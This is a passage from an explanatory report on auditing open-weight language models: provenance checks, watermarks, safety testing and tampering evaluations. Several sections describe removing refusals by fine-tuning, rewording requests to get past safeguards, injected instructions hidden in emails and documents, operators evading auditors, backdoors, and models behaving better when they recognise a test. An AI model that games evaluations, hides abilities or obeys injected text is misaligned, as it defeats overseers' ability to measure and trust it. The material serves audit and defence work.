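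The yellow zone reduces risk only if during the wait defenders fix the flaws that the model could exploit, or testing leads the developer to retrain it. Otherwise, a gradual release that ends in publication only postpones the risk, whether the delay lasts two weeks or two years. The framework partly allows for this by making society's ability to cope one of its factors, but measuring that ability is much harder than testing a model.

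One developer's caution also has limited effect if others don't share it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which advocates a similar tiered system, notes that a company can freely publish a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release.

### Limits on legitimate operators

A limit that survives modification also restricts people with good reasons to remove it. A public-health laboratory running a filtered model on its own cluster might find that it answers questions about viruses poorly. The evidence that filtering does no harm elsewhere doesn't cover virology, because O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their test of ordinary biology on the grounds that it overlapped too much with the forbidden subject. Their filters also removed many harmless documents. Bengio and colleagues describe the same conflict in programming, where the skills that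 make a model valuable to a software company can also help an attacker.

Hugging Face's investigators are another example. If GLM 5.2 had been permanently unable to analyse attack commands, they would have been no better off with it than with the hosted models.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. Defenders can reply that this also helps laboratories, which can supply the missing knowledge by putting their own papers in the prompt. This works for a question about one paper but less well for questions that need broad knowledge of the field, since the prompt has limited room. A laboratory could also fine-tune the model on a large specialist collection, although that would take much more data and effort than ordinary customisation. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce the number of harmless documents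 that filters remove.

Developers could also give legitimate specialists separate access. Thinking Machines wants vetted defenders to receive models early and be able to fine-tune them, and a developer could offer laboratories a hosted model that keeps the subject knowledge filtered out of the open-weight version. But the developer would then decide who counts as legitimate, and a laboratory with confidential samples would have to send its questions to somebody else's servers. This dependence may be acceptable for a few sensitive subjects, but encrypted weights would impose a similar one on every operator, including the many that only want to summarise letters or answer questions about pumps.

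## How can an auditor tell which model is running and what was changed?

An operator can change almost everything about a model it runs on its own machines, so the model name shown on a server is weak evidence of what is loaded. The auditor might work for a bank's risk team, a regulator, or a developer that suspects a breach of its licence. How much they can find out depends mostly on whether they can read the weights or can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access).

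### Hashes and signatures

An auditor who has the files can start with a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common type, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the hashes of the operator's files match those the developer published, the files are identical to the developer's.

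A digital signature also shows where the files came from. The developer signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaces both the weights and the list of hashes on a download page still can't produce a valid signature.

If the hashes differ, the auditor knows that something changed but not what. Converting the weights to another file format, quantising them and training away the refusals all produce completely different hashes. A match covers only the files the auditor checked, and the server may have loaded others.

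### Subtracting the original weights

If the auditor knows which model the operator started from, they can subtract its weights from the modified ones. Suppose a tiny model has a single table of nine weights:

```
original W            modified W′           difference W′ − W
 0.5   0.2  −0.1       0.6   0.4  −0.2       0.1   0.2  −0.1
 0.3  −0.4   0.6       0.5   0.0   0.4       0.2   0.4  −0.2
−0.2   0.1   0.7      −0.3  −0.1   0.8      −0.1  −0.2   0.1
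```

All nine weights changed. In the table of differences, the second row is twice the first, and the third row is the first with the signs reversed. Multiplying the column (1, 2, −1) by the row (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) gives the whole table, so the difference has rank 1. Nine unrelated edits would almost never produce this pattern, so somebody probably trained a rank-1 adapter and added it permanently to the weights.

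For a real table with 4,096 rows and columns, the auditor can use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits the difference into as many as 4,096 column-times-row patterns and measures the strength of each. A rank-16 adapter leaves at most sixteen patterns of any significant strength, while full fine-tuning usually leaves many more. If the modifier then quantised the model, rounding errors add many weak patterns, which can hide a faint adapter.

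Subtracting the original model's weights from the modified model's shows which layers changed and by how much. It doesn't show what the change does, since an adapter for loan decisions and one that removes refusals can have the same rank. The auditor also needs the correct original model, and the operator may not know or may not admit which one it was.

### Were two models trained independently?

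Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, and traces of them survive even long fine-tuning. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces to test whether two models share an origin. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are statistically independent, which is true if the models started from separate random numbers, even if their developers used the same training data.

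The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer has thousands of these units, and each unit has its own row of weights. Their order is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 5 still resembles the original unit 5. The software pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well the pairs preserve the original order:

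r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two paired units. Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The sum of d² is 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Unrelated models give values around zero. The software converts r into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

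Zhu and colleagues tested this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. They found all 69 related pairs, including one whose derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the p-value threshold. At 0.001, the test should wrongly flag one unrelated pair in a thousand. The researchers also compared two models they had trained on the same data, starting from different random numbers. Of the sixteen p-values they calculated, one was below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance. An auditor therefore needs a much stricter threshold than 0.05 before accusing anyone.

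A modifier can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version, which relies on a pair of tables found in the layers of many models. A modifier who reorders one table has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model stops working. The test matches the two models' hidden units once using each table, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved correctly on the 141 unrelated pairs. The test still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced a layer with one trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

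### Family trees

An independence test shows that two models are related but not which came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes how to work out the whole family tree from the weights. The method measures the distance between each pair of models, since a child is usually closer to its parent than to a more distant relative. It then uses the distribution of the weights to determine which model in each linked pair is the parent. This distribution tends to shift one way during general training and the other way during specialisation.

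In a trial on five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method recovered every link except one. The researchers first had to specify that these versions came from further general training rather than specialisation, and an auditor might not know this about an unfamiliar model family.

Extending this to all public models would require about 4.5 trillion pairwise comparisons, since Hugging Face has more than 3 million models. Auditors can skip most of them by comparing only models with similar architectures, but Casper and colleagues still consider a complete map infeasible with current methods. They add that existing methods mostly assume a single parent, while a merged model has several. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues for building such a map but acknowledges that most of the map is still blank.

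### Finding a parent from the answers alone

If the operator won't share the weights, the auditor can look for similarities in the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and the possible parent, and compare only the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The agreement is

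μ = number of prompts with the same first token / number of prompts.

No fixed value of μ proves a relationship, because unrelated models also agree sometimes. The auditor therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are definitely not its parents. Suppose that over 3,000 prompts it agrees with the possible parent 45% of the time and with the closest control 36% of the time. The difference is about seven times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The auditor reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

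The researchers tested this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (recall). Choosing the prompts on which the candidate models disagreed most reduced the number needed to about 500.

Using more prompts can also lower precision. In the harder of two collections of models, going from 500 to 2,000 random prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. The larger test picks up weaker similarities, some of which exist only because two developers used similar training text. The choice of control models affects precision even more. With four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. An auditor who suspects that a medical model is a copy needs other medical models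 as controls, or ordinary medical vocabulary may look like evidence of copying.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises methods that pick only the most similar candidate, as this method does when the auditor has no particular parent in mind. For a merged model, such methods can identify one parent and miss the others.

### Using the order of the training data

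A developer that kept records of its training run can use a stronger test, because models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the developer's training data, then check whether later texts tend to score higher. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model's scores would be independent of the training order, and the test gives exact p-values.

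The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.02 over 78,400 texts is 0.02 × √78,400 = 5.6 standard deviations from zero, giving a p-value of about 10^-8. At 64 tokens per text, that takes about 5 million tokens, the amount the researchers used for the OLMo family of models. They tested more than 40 derivatives of OLMo and another family, Pythia, and got p-values of about 10^-8 or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that further training had made much worse at predicting text, so someone modifying a model can apparently evade the test but may badly damage the model by doing so.

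The method also produced evidence (p = 10^-60) that the documentation for a Pythia model researchers often use lists the wrong version of its training dataset.

Few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. A developer can run the test privately, but a court or regulator would have to take the developer's word for the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

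### Is the server running the right model?

Sometimes the auditor knows which model should be running and only wants to check that it is. A hospital might pay a contractor to run GLM-5.3 on leased servers and wonder whether the contractor has replaced it with a cheaper model. The hospital can compare answers from the server with answers from a copy it trusts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares whole answers character by character or token by token. It checks whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 failed. The paper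 discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. A failure doesn't prove dishonesty, since undisclosed quantisation or a software error can also change the answers.

A newer test gets by with much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick an option at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at picking at random, and each has its own favourites. Suppose a trusted copy picks A, B and C 600, 300 and 100 times in 1,000 tries, while the contractor's server picks them 20, 20 and 10 times in 50. The auditor calculates how many of each answer to expect if both were the same model, and then

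χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected,

which comes to 9.3. Two identical models would differ this much only about 0.9% of the time.

The full test uses five such questions, each asked 50 times, for a total of 250 requests. It combines the five p-values so that one strong result can count even if the other questions show no difference. If the other four p-values in the example were all 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.047. The researchers tried all 240 ways to substitute one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to record the trusted model's answers beforehand.

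Different settings can cause a false alarm even if the model is correct. For example, the favourites may shift if the contractor has added its own system prompt. Most of these trials also covered only the case where the server replaces the model for every request. A contractor could instead send one request in ten to a cheaper model, which would leave most answers unchanged.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tackles both problems, using the auditor's own copy of the weights. Its software calculates how surprising each answer from the server would be if the right model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that make all the answers somewhat more or less predictable, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. The server fails if it gives more of these than the right model does under a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest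 services. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Versions of two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, never detected it when calibrated to allow for the same settings.

In the remaining cases, the result can depend heavily on details such as who hosts the model. Under ordinary user settings, the test detected an older Qwen model 69% of the time on one host but never on the developer's own platform.

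All these tests also depend on the server treating the auditor like any other user. The operators of a private cluster could recognise the five multiple-choice questions and send only those to the approved model. *API-TAIL* uses ordinary-looking prompts, which are harder to single out.

### Watermarks and planted fingerprints

The methods so far use traits that a model already has, which researchers often call its fingerprint. A watermark is a mark that somebody adds on purpose (*AdaptPrint*, 2026). In one common type, the software that picks each token slightly favours half of the vocabulary, and a secret key determines which half. A 200-token text without a watermark would contain about 100 favoured tokens. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly carries the watermark.

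This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the operator controls the software that picks the tokens and can turn the favouring off. The developer has to put the watermark into the weights instead, where later changes can damage it. Quantisation can round a small mark away, and merging dilutes it. If the mark adds δ to a weight W, averaging the marked model with the original gives

((W + δ) + W) / 2 = W + δ/2,

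and after three such merges only an eighth of the mark remains. Fine-tuning can overwrite it, since nothing in the new training rewards the model for keeping it.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested existing watermarks against all three kinds of change, and against pruning, which deletes some of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, it found that common modifications like these can make the watermarks undetectable.

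Newer watermarks seem to do better, although the evidence comes from their own designers. *MarkTune* (2025) starts with a watermark made by slightly and randomly changing the weights, then trains the model to make the mark easier to detect without making the text worse. It reports that the mark is very robust to weight changes and to rewording of the text. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it with several fine-tuned models, three merging methods and repeated merges. It finds that merging with the unmarked original approximates the worst case well, as the arithmetic above suggests.

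A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase. This is technically a harmless backdoor, and an auditor can check for it with a single question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such a fingerprint survived extensive fine-tuning. However, an operator that suspects a fingerprint can filter out strange inputs, and once the phrase becomes public, anyone can train the model not to respond to it.

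None of this helps if the developer released the model unmarked. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for 16 popular open-weight models and model families and found no mention of watermarks or any other provenance method. Some developers may use such methods without saying so.

### What defeats each method

| Method | Merged parents | Distillation | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
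| Hash or signature | Shows only that the files differ | Shows only that the files differ | Loading other files than the ones the auditor checks |
| Subtraction | Mixes the changes from all parents | Fails, as the student need not share any weights | Reordering the hidden units |
| Independence test | Cannot measure each parent's share | Treats the student as unrelated | Reordering defeats the basic version only |
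| Agreement between answers | May name only one parent | May mistake a student for a fine-tuned copy | Altering the answers |
| Order of training data | Worked on averages of models from one family | Largely untested | Heavy retraining, which can ruin the model |
| Endpoint test | Detects a difference but not its cause | Detects a difference but not its cause | Sending the auditor's questions to the approved model |
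| Watermark in the weights | Weakens the mark | Can remove it | Combining several modifications |

Distillation is the hardest case because the student can inherit much of the teacher's behaviour without any of its weights. Whether the student counts as a derivative depends partly on the definition. An independence test is correct when it finds no relationship between the two models' weights, but a developer whose licence also covers models trained on its outputs would want the student identified as a derivative.

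Many of the accuracy figures also come from tests in which nobody was trying to hide anything. Nikolić and colleagues say this about their method, and the more recent *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. These methods are therefore better at finding a forgotten parent model in a company's registry than at catching someone determined to conceal it.

### The cost of a false accusation

Nikolić and colleagues point out that a wrong verdict might lead a company to start legal action, or to withdraw a working model and retrain it from a different parent. If an auditor misses a derivative, a known flaw in the parent stays in use.

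False accusations become a bigger problem when an auditor searches widely. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 models, of which 20 derive from its own. A test that finds 17 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 would produce about 37 accusations, about 20 of them false. The precision figures from published experiments don't apply to a search like this. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives, a far higher share than a developer would expect in a wide search. Precision rose to nearly 100% when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance.

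A method can also look better than it is if its designers adjust it on the same models they use to judge it. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a method for judging whether two services belong to the same model family by comparing how many tokens each counts in the same text. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it, but on a fresh set it recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess.

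An auditor with only black-box evidence can reduce the risk of error by repeating the test on another day, adding controls from the same field and trying a second method that relies on a different trait. If the results still point to an undisclosed parent model, the next step is to ask the operator for the weights, or for access to them under a confidentiality agreement. An independence test on the weights can then settle most cases that don't involve distillation.

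## How are a modified model's behaviour and safety tested?

After establishing which model is running, an auditor still has to find out how it behaves. Auditors usually give the original and modified models the same test and compare the results. For example, a hospital that has fine-tuned an open-weight model to summarise discharge letters could use this comparison to help decide whether its clerks can safely use the model.

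### Choosing what to test

The auditor starts with how the hospital will use the model, because a general safety score is a poor guide to how safely it writes discharge letters. The model might leave out an allergy, change a dose or repeat another patient's details from its training data. Clerks may also ask it about other things, so the audit should check whether it refuses too often or too rarely.

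The hospital sets a limit for each harm before anyone sees the results. For example, it might decide that the share of summaries with a wrong dose may rise by no more than one percentage point. If it waited, it would be tempted to choose a limit that the model had already met.

### Fixing the configuration

The auditor then records the complete release that the hospital runs, the number format, and the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Apart from the modification, both models should run under the same conditions.

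For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To rule out mistakes in the set-up, it reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests. It also found that scores on maths tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. An auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with the original could mistake this effect for damage from fine-tuning if they used the prompt only with the original.

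Published scores for the same model can also differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) released two weeks later. It is therefore safer for operators to test the original model themselves than to compare their modified version with a published score.

Changing several settings at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference in behaviour. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, using step-by-step reasoning and the provider's filter, to K3 on another company's servers without either. If K3 behaves worse on the other company's servers, the cause could be the missing filter, the missing reasoning or the host. Separating these causes would take more runs that change one setting at a time.

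The hospital should test its model with the filters on to see what clerks will experience, and again with them off to see how much the hospital depends on them.

### How many prompts are enough?

If the model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The auditor can calculate the highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with a clean result:

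(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%.

A model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If a model passes all 300, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.1%. A hospital that summarises 20,000 letters a month could have almost 200 failures a month with a model that passed all 300 trials.

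Comparing two models takes more prompts because chance affects both results. The number needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equally good models. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the auditor needs about 765 prompts per model. With only 300, the chance of detecting it falls to about 40%. An equally large rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,840 prompts, since the results vary more at higher failure rates.

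Using the same prompts for both models can reduce these numbers. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, both models fail on 8, only the original fails on 2, and only the modified model fails on 16. The 8 shared failures are no evidence of which model is worse. If the models were equally good, the other 18 failures would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 2 only about 0.1% of the time. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared the modified model's 24 failures with the original's 10 would get a p-value of about 1.5%, which is weaker evidence.

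All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one ten times, the model may treat all ten versions alike. In the worst case, 300 clean answers provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

Long tests often have very small samples because each run is expensive. In the joint UK–US assessment, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The two strongest closed models had succeeded in six and seven attempts. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as wide as one success against six about 6% of the time. Average progress is more informative because it uses every run. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5.

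### Unrepresentative prompts and unreliable graders

Even a large test can be misleading if its prompts differ from the real work. Suppose 5% of the hospital's letters contain an unusual dose. The original model gets 4% of these wrong and 0.1% of the others, or about 0.3% overall. If fine-tuning triples the error rate on unusual doses, the overall rate rises only to about 0.7%.

A random sample of 300 letters would contain about 15 with unusual doses. The expected number of errors among them would rise from 0.6 to 1.8, which is too small a change for an auditor to notice. Testing about 180 unusual doses per model would detect the change with 80% power. The auditor can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by how common the group is.

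People can check a few hundred answers by hand, but larger tests usually rely on another language model as the grader, and its mistakes distort the comparison. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. A true failure rate of 1% looks like

0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%,

and a true rate of 3% looks like 4.6%. The measured rise is smaller than the real one, and most of the failures reported for the better model are false. The auditor now needs about 1,830 prompts per model instead of 765.

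Fine-tuning can also change a model's style, and the grader may score answers lower or higher because of the new style. To check for this, people should grade a sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

Test results also depend on what the grader measures. CAISI used model graders to judge whether answers fully complied with harmful requests and, separately, to count the relevant details in them. Prompts designed to get around GLM-5.2's refusals often reduced the amount of detail in its answers. A grader that recorded only whether the model complied could therefore count a useless answer as a serious failure. CAISI's biology test did not check accuracy, so even a detailed answer could still be wrong.

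### Comparing the results and deciding when to test again

Finding no significant difference does not prove that the modification is safe. Suppose the original model gives a wrong dose in 8 of 765 summaries, and the modified one in 12. Treating the two sets of summaries as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.7. If the hospital had set a limit of one point on any rise, it could not conclude from this test that the modified model meets it. The hospital could test more letters or keep the original model.

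Testing for many harms produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 unrelated harms at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. The auditor can use a stricter threshold, or repeat any part of the test that gives a surprising result, using new prompts.

An audit applies only to the configuration that the auditor tested. The table suggests how much to repeat after a change.

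| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Base model, fine-tuning, merging or quantisation | Everything, including refusals |
| System prompt, chat template or filter | Refusals and every task that depends on it |
| Serving software or type of GPU | A short fixed set of prompts, then more if the answers differ |
| Tools or documents the model can use | Every harm that the new access makes possible |
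| Users or purpose | Everything, starting with a new list of harms |
| Someone publishes a new way around safeguards | Resistance to that method |

### How much access an auditor needs

The hospital's own staff can inspect everything, but an outside auditor may have only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because documents alone don't provide concrete evidence about the system. This access lets the auditor ask new questions and requires no knowledge of how the model works. It also avoids some risks of fuller access. For example, an auditor who took a copy of the hospital's weights might also be taking traces of patient records.

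*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for fuller access. An auditor who can read and change the weights can search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to see what it can do. Information about the training data and earlier tests also helps the auditor decide where to look. The two papers are compatible because black-box access can be necessary but not sufficient.

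The hospital can give an auditor full access to its modified model without handing over a copy, by letting the auditor work on the hospital's machines and take away only the results.

### Tampering evaluations

Black-box tests find only some of the ways a model can fail, because nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. They tested whether deliberately modifying a model reveals more of these failures.

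The researchers used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. This produced 64 models, and they added one from another team for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

The original model got 70% of the multiple-choice questions right. After the most successful suppression method, it got 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, so an auditor with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering method raised it to 66%.

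On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. AISI then supplied a prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models. Tampering evaluations are therefore useful to an operator even if its users cannot change the weights, because the evaluations give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract.

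The results of the eleven attacks also overlapped, and three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. An auditor with a limited budget can probably learn most of what matters from a few attacks of different kinds. But all the models came from one small Llama model, so larger models may behave differently.

A tampering evaluation also has to measure whether the modified model is still useful. TAR, the method that trains against simulated changes, resisted most of the fine-tuning in this experiment, but its best version scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. *TamperBench* (2026), a standard collection of tampering methods and tests, therefore measures both harmfulness and general ability after each change.

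### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a tampering evaluation of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

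The refusal rate fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. In OpenAI's biology tests, the modified model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3–5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model that could search the web. The hacking version barely improved on the original. On the simulated networks, every model failed every time without hints, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management.

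According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well, on most of the biology tests.

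The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But they also used limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a determined adversary might get more capability out of the model. OpenAI also had an interest in releasing the model, although it involved outside testers and published the study's weaknesses.

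The study also helps explain why filtering had so little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had only roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, which was much milder filtering than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. The modified gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction.

### How many developers test for tampering?

Few developers seem to do anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four evaluation criteria, PE1 to PE4, to cover risks that tests designed for closed models do not account for. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The criteria are the paper's own, and a developer that tested its model without disclosing it might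 look like one that did no testing.

Individual releases follow the same pattern. Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering tests before publishing Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to CAISI, Z.AI reported no benchmark results for hacking, safeguards or agent security when it released GLM-5.2. Operators therefore often have no developer results to compare with their own.

### What government testers have found

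Government institutes fill part of this gap. In the United States the work falls to CAISI, now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute's job as evaluating both American and foreign systems, including for possible backdoors.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks without an explicitly malicious purpose. An auditor who tested only openly malicious requests would have thought the model much safer than it was. CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. The 31 publicly known attacks it tried all failed, but attacks that an automated system adapted to the model sometimes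 succeeded.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint assessment either. But it never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 tasks on average.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the delay was still within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July. The delay can differ for other skills. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models overall, compared with AISI's five months on short hacking tasks.

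These evaluations cover the models as their developers released them, so they do not measure how a hospital's fine-tuned version behaves. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its trained safeguards removed, and says its results measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. A hospital can still check its test method by running one of the public tests on the original weights and comparing its score with the published one.

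### When a model recognises a test

CAISI keeps some of its tests private because a model may have seen a public test, or something very like it, during training. Z.AI described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On a private test, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Familiarity with the public test could explain part of the difference between the public and private results, though the private test may also demand different skills. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it blocked websites containing solutions so that the model couldn't look them up.

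A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if it has not seen the questions before. Invented names, oddly tidy documents or an obvious temptation to misbehave can all be clues. If the model behaves better when it detects them, the measured failure rate will be too low.

Test recognition can also distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the original and fine-tuned versions of the hospital's model both fail 4% of the time in ordinary use and never when they recognise a test. If the original recognises 50% of the tests and the fine-tuned version 80%, their measured failure rates will be 2% and 0.8%. Fine-tuning would appear to have made the model much safer, although it still fails just as often in ordinary use.

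An operator has an advantage here because it can build tests from its own records. Real discharge letters, for example, contain few of the clues that give away an artificial test. The letters still need to have names removed and to be protected like other patient data. The operator can also compare the test's failure rate with the rate staff find when they check a random sample of everyday answers. If the everyday rate is clearly higher, the test is missing some of the failures that occur in normal use.

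Auditors can also read a model's written reasoning for comments about being tested. Agarwal's audit looked for test awareness in Kimi K3, but one of its two configurations had reasoning switched off, so it produced no written reasoning to check. Even with reasoning on, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

If testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, fine-tuning it to do the task well may bring the ability out. Fine-tuning is less useful for finding out how the model normally behaves, because it changes that behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In the extreme case, a model with a backdoor that makes it misbehave only after a secret phrase could pass all 765 prompts.

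## Can an audit find behaviour hidden in the weights?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a name, appears in its input. A model can also have a concealed aim, a tendency that affects many of its answers but that its replies don't reveal when someone asks about it. Ordinary tests can miss both. In blind trials, auditors using more specialised methods still miss many planted behaviours and sometimes flag models that have none.

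### How hidden behaviour gets into a model

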